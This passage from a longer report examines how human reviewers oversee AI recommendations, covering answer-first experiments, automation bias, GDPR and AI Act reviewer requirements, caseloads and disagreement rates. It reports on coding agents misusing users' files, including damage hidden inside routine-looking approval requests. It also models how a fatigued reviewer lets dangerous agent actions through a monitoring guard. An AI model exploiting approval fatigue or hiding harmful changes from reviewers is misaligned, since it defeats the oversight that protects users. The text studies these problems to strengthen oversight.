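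Judging whether advice was good can be harder than measuring how much it changed people's answers. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. In the AI sessions, the students recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Scored against the labels in a public database, they were right 60.4% of the time without the AI and 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain. Three radiology doctors then graded the images afresh and, as a panel, judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the students scored 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

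The panel's members often disagreed with one another, so their verdict isn't certain either. But the researchers had trained the AI on labels from the same database, so a student who copied one of the database's mistakes from the AI would have been marked correct. An auditor can use a record of first answers to see who changed their answers, but needs an answer key that doesn't share the AI's errors to judge whether they were right to do so.

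### The early experiments on answering first

Recording a first answer may also change the decision, which is why designers first adopted it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to get it.

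When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using one of three designs meant to make them think. People with no AI picked correctly 49% of the time, so the designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the designs made no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%). The three designs also did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering before seeing the AI's suggestion works better than the other two.

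*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion along with the image. The other eight gave their own diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's opinion. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed.

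Answering first made the radiologists more independent of the AI, for better and for worse. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the results were:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's opinion with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

If the results are taken at face value, answering first lowered accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right and raised it by 4 points when the AI was wrong. It would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong about 6% of the time. The differences are rough because there were so few radiologists, but they suggest that answering first makes reviewers resist good advice as well as bad. A clinic might still accept lower overall accuracy to avoid a particular kind of mistake.

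### Newer tests of the order

Reading order matters in radiology because an early suggestion can strongly influence a radiologist's judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 46% correctly.

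An essay in TIME, co-written by a member of a Duke University team that tested an AI for brain scans, advises radiologists to read the scan carefully first and use the AI as a second opinion. That is sensible for a tool that raises false alarms, as this one did, but the team's finding was about the tool's errors, not the order of reading.

Recent experiments directly comparing the two orders have had conflicting results. Hussein Keke and colleagues gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People with no help got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. Those who first had a chance to answer alone got 38% on that attempt and 67% after they could consult ChatGPT. They also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as those who had it from the start. ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so while the experiment shows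 that a failed attempt can lead people to consult a good adviser, it can't show whether the attempt helps them reject bad advice.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors work through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and doctors using ordinary references scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

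The doctors who answered first also influenced the AI, because they pasted their answers into it along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. This happened even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard the doctor's answer. An organisation that collects first answers should therefore keep them where the AI can't read them, because otherwise the AI's agreement with them will mean very little.

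Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that they said had been 96% accurate in testing. The AI got 90% of the first ten recordings right, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

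On the last ten recordings, where the AI was always wrong, participants who had answered before seeing its answer got 52% right in the end, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who answered first had not got significantly worse during the session, but they gave up correct answers because the AI disagreed. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers had also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last ten recordings, which may itself have confused people.

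These doctors' first answers show that they could have caught many of the errors, but they approved the wrong recommendations anyway. A reviewer who gives a good first answer is therefore able to judge the case, but may still not act on that judgment. On a yes-or-no question, every correct first answer disagrees with a wrong AI recommendation, so a hospital that compared the logged first answers with the AI's recommendations would have seen the problem growing, even though the doctors did not.

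Confidence may explain part of the difference between the veterinary radiologists who kept their answers and the doctors who changed theirs to match the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had already answered. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, whether or not the AI was right. If half of the people at one level of confidence switched, about 37% would switch at the next. In the heart-sound experiment, participants' confidence in their first answers fell as the AI got worse, although their accuracy did not. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants had begun to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Professional experience made no difference to the results.

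Breast screening can use a different order, in which a second radiologist reviews someone else's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second readers did not commit to a view before seeing the first opinion. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a colleague. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first, partly because this AI made more mistakes than the human first readers.

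Deciding first reduced over-reliance for the meal photographs and, weakly, for the X-rays of dogs, but not for the heart recordings, so the claim in *Trusting the Tool* that it reduces over-reliance needs qualifying. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three designs of this sort did not reduce how much biased AI recommendations influenced judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

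### What answering first costs

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation took little or no extra time in these studies. The veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did, but the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers removed six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

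People's dislike of the procedure may be a bigger obstacle. Participants in the meal experiment tended to dislike the most effective designs, and they rated the designs that made them think as more complex than the ordinary ones. The veterinary radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, although a disagreement is a good time to ask for one.

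Reviewers may also become defensive about their first answer. A radiologist who has already marked a scan as clear may treat the AI's contrary opinion as a challenge, and then rationalise their own mistake instead of the AI's. An organisation could reduce this by treating the first answer as a draft and not holding it against the reviewer. We can only guess whether that would have changed the minds of the eight veterinary radiologists.

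### Being told to think

Some designs still show people the AI's work first but make them answer a question about it before they approve it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only had to click a button marked "Proceed".

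The paper concludes that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. It did significantly better than the what-if prompt, but not significantly better than the "Proceed" button. However, after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate assessment were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with the button alone. The two analyses are hard to reconcile, and together they give an organisation little reason to adopt the prompt.

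In the unadjusted results, people who saw the prompt revised their rating of the draft more often than those who clicked the button. A revision is useful only if it makes the rating more accurate, which an auditor could overlook by treating any revision as evidence of reflection. GPT-4o wrote both the plans and the questions about their assumptions, so the questions could easily have omitted a mistaken premise that the model failed to detect. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but they were not significantly more accurate with them than with the button.

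### "I don't know"

Reviewers sometimes have no basis for approving or rejecting a recommendation, and the honest response is to say so. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice changes people's willingness to admit they don't know. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort.

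In the first experiment, people left 36% of the questions unanswered or said they didn't know when they had no AI, and 6% when they could ask one. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments offered some participants money: 10 cents for each right answer, a 10-cent penalty for each wrong one and nothing for "I don't know". The second of these three had 843 participants, and those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question. The results were:

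| | "I don't know" | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% |

People were more cautious when money was at stake. They asked the AI less often, and more of their answers were right. But they still answered far too often, since under those rules answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Based on the figures in the table, the average participant with the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it.

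The AI also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake. In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, as in most sign-off systems, and "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

An AI that is nearly always wrong is an extreme case, and people may behave differently with a reliable one. The stakes were also tiny compared with a professional's reputation or a patient's health. Nobody in these experiments had to answer before seeing the advice, so we don't know whether answering first would keep people willing to admit ignorance. But a sign-off screen could at least offer "I can't tell from this file" as a first answer. If a reviewer chooses it and approves the recommendation ten seconds later, the record shows that the approval added nothing to the AI's opinion.

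### Minutes, override reasons and boilerplate

Courts rarely have a first answer to look at, so they turn to what people wrote during or after the decision. Board minutes, the usual example, have a great advantage over testimony because somebody normally writes them before anyone knows how the decision will turn out. Disney's directors had to recall in testimony a meeting from nine years earlier, after the deal had gone wrong and shareholders had sued.

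Directors can lose a defence when minutes are missing, as they did in the Star Entertainment case, where the record contained no decision for the business judgment rule to protect. But the presence of a sentence in the minutes proves much less than its absence. Whoever drafts the minutes knows that a judge may read them, and can easily add that the board "discussed the proposal at length", or that directors made the independent assessment Australian law requires before they rely on advice.

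Minutes are better evidence when they record something that could have gone against the proposal. If Trans Union's minutes had read, "Asked how he reached his range, Mr Romans said he had studied what a buyer could borrow, and had not valued the company," they would have shown that a director had asked the right question. That answer would also have made the sale much harder to approve at that meeting, so a board that only wanted tidy records would be unlikely to record it.

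Hospitals collect reasons on a larger scale. A prescribing system may warn a doctor that two drugs interact and require the doctor to pick or type a reason before overriding the warning. A doctor who has thought about the patient might choose "benefit outweighs risk", but so might one who only wants to dismiss the warning. Taken together, the reasons can still help the hospital oversee the system. If doctors explain most overrides of one warning by saying that the patient has taken both drugs for years, the hospital should probably change the warning. But the reasons are weak evidence of whether a particular doctor was careful.

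Boilerplate is the extreme case of a reason that would have been the same whatever the recommendation. "Consistent with policy" fits a mistaken denial as well as a sound one, and the remark in the web-agent study that the overall process looked reasonable was just as generic. An organisation can test for boilerplate by giving a colleague the written reason and five case files, and asking which file it belongs to. A reason specific enough to pass this test may still be a rationalisation. The Cigna doctor's reason for rejecting the vitamin D appeal, for example, was specific to that patient.

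Good written reasoning doesn't guarantee a good decision. Everett and colleagues had every doctor list the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and graded the lists. The two groups' scores on these lists differed by only 0.4 points, but their scores for final diagnoses and next steps differed by 8.9 points.

### Reasons for approving as well as rejecting

Many procedures ask for a reason only when the reviewer says no. Utah's judges have to explain why they deny a warrant, and doctors have to explain why they override a warning. Rejecting a recommendation therefore takes more work than approving it. If a reason takes two minutes to write, a reviewer who is unsure can save two minutes by approving. The annotation experiment with 2,784 people suggests that such small differences in effort affect decisions, because participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra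 work.

Requiring reasons for approvals as well as rejections would remove that imbalance. But at two minutes per reason, a reviewer who rejects 5 of 100 cases would spend more than three hours writing instead of ten minutes. Most of the recommendations would be right and need little comment, so reviewers would soon start pasting the same sentence or asking a chatbot to write one. Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals would take less time, but reviewers would have to learn which cases were in the sample only after deciding. Otherwise, they could review only those cases carefully.

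It isn't clear that writing a reason for an approval helps reviewers catch errors. Ghosh and colleagues had all their participants write feedback on the drafts, and Everett and colleagues had all their doctors write out the evidence, so neither experiment can isolate the effect of writing. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to explain only their rejections, every decision or nothing, and compare how many wrong recommendations each group approved. It would also have to separate the effect of writing from the effect of knowing that someone will read it, since being answerable to someone could change how carefully people review even if writing itself does nothing.

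A rule that requires less work would combine the two records. The reviewer gives a first answer, and the system asks for a reason only if the AI's recommendation differs from it. The reviewer has to explain what settled the disagreement whether they switch or keep their answer, so neither choice takes more work. The assessor who went from 40 days to 67 might write, "I had missed the burnt wiring in photograph 12," and an auditor could check that photograph.

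## The reviewer's authority, accountability and workload

A reviewer can read the file, see that a recommendation is wrong and still approve it, because overriding it would count against them or because 200 more cases are waiting. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT reported that NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, had set its staff a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation centres within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. For a 20-day stay, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, some patients could stay longer, but shorter stays had to roughly offset the extra days. UnitedHealth said the algorithm did not decide coverage, but the target still gave employees a strong reason not to speak up when they could see that a patient needed another week.

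Judges in corporate cases rarely have to consider whether a board had the authority to reject a recommendation, because a board can reject whatever its managers propose. They ask instead how it reached its decision. A claims reviewer or a junior recruiter answers to a boss and may not have the same freedom, so the rules on personal data and AI add tests about the reviewer's position.

### What regulators require

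The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the restriction, in Article 22, covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. In guidelines that they first adopted in 2017, Europe's data protection authorities described the human involvement that takes a decision outside the rule. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must consider all the relevant data, and a token gesture does not count. Other rules contain similar conditions:

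| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with its guidelines | A reviewer with authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all relevant data | In force |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | A reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
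| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system that people can understand, override and stop, and overseers with competence, training and authority | Applies from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products |

The AI Act's duties on human oversight are not yet binding. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 partly because the technical standards were late. The UK rule comes from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which also made automated decisions easier to use. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March 2026, *Automated decision-making, including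 profiling*. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her, and SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A bank therefore can't assume that a refusal counts as a human decision because an employee signed it.

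Regulators have acted against companies under Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber, which had automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or because of low ratings. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case says there is no final judicial decision yet. Enforcement is harder when a company does employ a reviewer. In 2023, in a separate case brought by drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber staff's involvement in some dismissals was little more than symbolic.

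TechDispatch's *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, sets a stricter standard, under which oversight is meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions. The paper does not offer this as a legal interpretation. The people who judged used-car prices in the earlier experiment would fail that test however much authority they had, because they were right less often than the AI. An auditor can check a reviewer's authority by reading a job description, but has to measure decisions to find out whether the reviewer improves them.

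### Recruiters who skipped the red files

The ICO's work on recruitment shows that a reviewer can meet the formal conditions and still judge only some of the cases. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many used tools that score candidates on written answers and skills tests. Most of the employers thought they were making the decisions themselves, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand.

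The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a typical case in which a manager sees a red, amber or green score for each candidate and can open the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

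This manager has the authority to advance a candidate marked red, the training to assess one and access to the answers. An auditor looking only at averages might miss the problem. Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 40 green, 60 amber and 100 red. The manager spends four minutes on each green candidate, one minute on each amber and three seconds on each red. The average is about 68 seconds, and the log shows that the manager handled each candidate individually. If the tool has overrated ten weak candidates as green and underrated ten good ones as red, the manager may catch most of the weak ones but will miss nearly all of the good ones. An auditor should therefore calculate any process marker separately for each kind of recommendation.

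The manager's behaviour makes sense for the employer, who has 40 promising candidates for one job and loses little by missing another good one, but that candidate may miss out on the job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by trying to regrade everything themselves, but one group thought of looking for students who had failed because the AI marked them too low. A recruiter could similarly spend some of the time on red candidates, especially those just below the line.

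The ICO gives employers two options. They can make sure someone properly considers every candidate, or they can accept that the rejections are automated and provide the legal safeguards, which include telling candidates about the decision and letting them contest it before a person. The second option may be more honest for an employer with thousands of applicants. The ICO does not count the people who configured the scoring tool as human involvement, because they did their work before anyone applied.

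The ICO found that managers skipped part of the review. It did not measure how many of the rejected candidates deserved to go through, so its findings don't show how many mistakes the managers would have caught by reading the red files.

### Permission to disagree

A reviewer who is formally allowed to override an AI may still be afraid to do so. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) reports the ICO's view that reviewers need both the authority to override and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it.

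Even small penalties can change decisions. Suppose a reviewer expects ten units of blame for overriding a recommendation that turns out to be right, but only two for approving one that turns out to be wrong, because "the system recommended it" is an acceptable excuse. If *p* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, the expected blame is 2*p* for approving it and 10(1 − *p*) for overriding it. Overriding is safer for the reviewer only if *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%. A reviewer who is 80% sure that the AI is wrong, but cares only about avoiding blame, will therefore approve the recommendation.

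From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. The explanations included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the system was objective. Giving the clerks more formal power would not have solved any of these problems.

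One remedy is to make a mistaken approval as visible as a mistaken override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations review cases where people agreed with the system as well as cases where they disagreed. An auditor can also ask to see the last few overrides and find out what happened to the people who made them. Other reviewers will have noticed if a manager questioned each of those people but never questioned an approval.

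The authority to reject a recommendation does not make a reviewer good at using it. The same book cites research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old habits. Judges are about as free to disagree as a reviewer can be, but they can use that freedom to ignore sound advice as well as to correct bad advice. Authority therefore allows a reviewer to correct an error but does little to predict whether they will.

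### Competence

The tests also require competence, but qualifications don't reliably show it. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms much better than novices did, but experience made no difference among doctors classifying heart recordings. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts are especially likely to over-rely on AI when a task falls slightly outside their field, as when an experienced programmer, whom most auditors would consider qualified, supervises an agent writing in an unfamiliar language.

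Reviewers can also lose skill by using the system they are supposed to check. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop. But if using the AI did cause it, a hospital that tests its reviewers only when it appoints them won't notice if they get worse.

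The third condition, reviewing more than the score, is easier to check. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* summarises it as considering all the input data, weighing up the recommendation and taking additional factors into account. A recruiter who has read a candidate's CV may know something that the scoring tool didn't take into account. If the screen shows only the word "red", even the most competent recruiter has no basis for judging the recommendation.

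### Answerable for what?

Laux and Ruschemeier list a person's accountability for outcomes among the factors that researchers think influence automation bias. The best-known experiment is *Accountability and automation bias*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in which people did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. The researchers held some participants accountable for overall performance or accurate decisions, and others for something narrower, such as speed, or for nothing in particular. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

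If this result carries over to sign-off, an insurer that assesses its reviewers on cases closed per hour is making them accountable for the wrong thing. The evidence from professionals is weaker, though. In an earlier study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but that may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to work carefully.

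Researchers disagree about whether people judge better when they answer for their procedure or for their outcomes. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that accountability for procedure improved people's judgments, while accountability for outcomes mostly made them noisier. But in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability, and found that forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their procedure. The gap grew over time.

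The two results may be compatible. Forecasters in a long tournament learn how their predictions turned out and can adjust, but people in a short laboratory session can't. A reviewer who approves loans will eventually see some defaults, while a recruiter never finds out how a rejected candidate would have performed. Making that recruiter accountable for accuracy has little effect unless someone checks a sample of the rejections. In this research, "procedure" also meant a way of thinking that people had to be able to defend, which is much more demanding than ticking boxes on a form.

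How carefully reviewers think also depends on whom they answer to. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. A manager who complains about the backlog every morning doesn't meet these conditions, because the reviewer knows the manager wants cases cleared quickly.

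None of these experiments involved signing off on a language model's recommendations. They give an organisation reason to try holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, but not to assume that putting their names on a form will have the same effect. In the film trivia experiments, paying people for right answers made them more cautious, but most still followed an AI that was nearly always wrong.

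### Four hundred cases a day

A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day without a break has 72 seconds for each, enough time for an ordinary reader to read 288 words. If ten of the cases need 15 minutes each, the remaining 390 get about 51 seconds each. Giving every case five minutes would take more than 33 hours, so the organisation would need at least five reviewers.

This calculation is possible before any reviews begin, unlike a log of minutes spent on each case. A two-minute approval of a long file may mean that the reviewer was careless, but a caseload of 400 means that whoever set it did not expect anyone to read long files. An auditor who finds fast approvals should check the caseload before blaming the reviewer.

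Current rules contain little about caseload. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks list what overseers should be able to do, but barely cover whether they realistically can at each decision. The AI Act requires the company that builds a system to keep overseers aware of automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the organisation using the system controls the workload and working environment, which also cause the bias. An on-screen warning won't help much if workload leaves the reader only 72 seconds.

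### A reviewer who tires

More human review may make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a coding agent whose actions pass through an automatic guard. The guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions through and sends the rest to a person. If it sends too few, dangerous actions get through without review, but if it sends too many, the person tires and starts approving dangerous ones.

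In the model, the reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. At review number *n*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews, but is catching only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the model on 125 possible actions, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or too dangerous to allow.

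| Reviews before the person starts to tire | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, sending the reviewer only some of the actions is safer than sending all of them, but increasing the capacity helps even more. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, choosing the best share cuts failures from 57% to 42%, and raising the capacity to 50 cuts them to 22%. An organisation may therefore gain more from adding reviewers or shortening shifts than from adjusting the guard.

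These figures come from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each case after a certain point. If people tired more slowly, or recovered during breaks, reviewing everything might be the safest policy. The guard was also poor at recognising danger in these deliberately difficult examples, which is why so much gets through even at the best setting.

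Data from real clinics support part of the model. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 clinicians responded to computerised alerts and reminders. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder in the same appointment, and clinicians also accepted fewer when more of them were repeats. They found no effect of workload itself, and no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time. Repeated, uninformative interruptions may do more harm than the total amount of work. If so, removing pointless requests would help even if the reviewer's total workload stayed the same.

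### Approvals that nobody reads

People who use coding agents on their own computers should be unusually motivated reviewers, because they have complete authority over the agent and lose their own files if it makes a mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, posted by users and security researchers between February 2024 and March 2026. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%.

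In 80 reports (28% of the total), the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, known as "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues attribute this to approval fatigue, since a session can otherwise involve hundreds of approval requests. In 31 reports (11%), the approval request contained too little information for the user. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever code the file contains. The two counts add up to more than 105, so at least six reports involved both problems.

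These percentages do not measure how risky automatic approval is, because people post when something has gone wrong and nobody knows how many sessions in YOLO mode ended well. In 83 of the 290 reports, the author described a weakness without demonstrating any harm. The reports do suggest that authority and a personal stake are not enough to make sign-off informed when the requests are too frequent or too obscure.

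Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, is designed to ask the user for approval less often. It lets an agent work on a provisional version of the files and then shows the user the changes to accept or discard. It still asks before the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary set-up and interrupted the user less. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the harmful changes stayed provisional until the user decided whether to accept them. The user still has to spot the damage in a list of changes, but only once, at the end, instead of hundreds of times during the work.

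### Who takes the blame

Requiring a named person to approve each decision can protect the organisation by shifting blame onto that person. TechDispatch cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator in this position. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

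The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows how this can happen. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the backup driver was looking at a phone. US safety investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had some control, because they could have braked, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that rarely needed help, which people are known to do badly.

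A loan reviewer with 400 cases a day may have even less control than that driver had. If the reviewer approves a loan on the basis of a forged payslip, the bank can hold the reviewer responsible for signing, although nobody could have investigated the payslip in the 72 seconds available for each case. On this view, adding a human approver can be worse than adding nobody, because it gives the bank someone to blame without really protecting customers.

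Responsibility should follow control, and signing a form does not transfer it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a principle called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. That person may be the manager who chose the AI or set the caseload. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports the ICO's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI acts autonomously. It would be strange if a company that can't pass this responsibility to its AI could pass it to a junior employee who approves what the AI produces.

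This reply is convincing as a principle, but it doesn't stop a company from paying the fine and dismissing the reviewer. Removing the reviewer's name would not be a good solution either, since the flight-task experiment suggests that people check more carefully when they have to answer for their accuracy. The organisation could record the conditions of each approval next to the name, including how many cases the reviewer had that day, what the screen showed and who set the caseload. The reviewer would then be accountable for ignoring a mismatch clearly shown on the screen, while a manager who allowed 72 seconds for a 30-page file would be accountable for what the reviewer had no time to read.

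## Disagreement rates and planted errors

The *disagreement rate* is the share of AI recommendations that a human reviewer rejects. An organisation that has people approve recommendations usually has this figure already, and a rate near zero looks like rubber-stamping.

The disagreement rate depends only on how often the AI is wrong (*w*), the share of its wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects (*c*), and the share of its right ones the reviewer rejects (*f*).

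disagreement rate = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

An auditor who knows only the disagreement rate can't work out the other three numbers. A reviewer who rejects 2% of recommendations may be catching every error of an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, or only a tenth of the errors of an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. Reviewers B and C in the earlier example had the same rate, although one caught most errors and the other was guessing.

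### Clerks, police officers and judges

In Polish job centres, clerks overrode the scoring system described earlier in fewer than 1% of cases at first and fewer than 4% over a longer period. The labour ministry tuned the system to put 20% of unemployed people in the first group, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and later changed the shares to 15%, 70% and 15%. It did no statistical analysis of whether the groups matched people's needs. There was therefore no standard for calling a score right or wrong, and nobody can say how many the clerks should have overridden.

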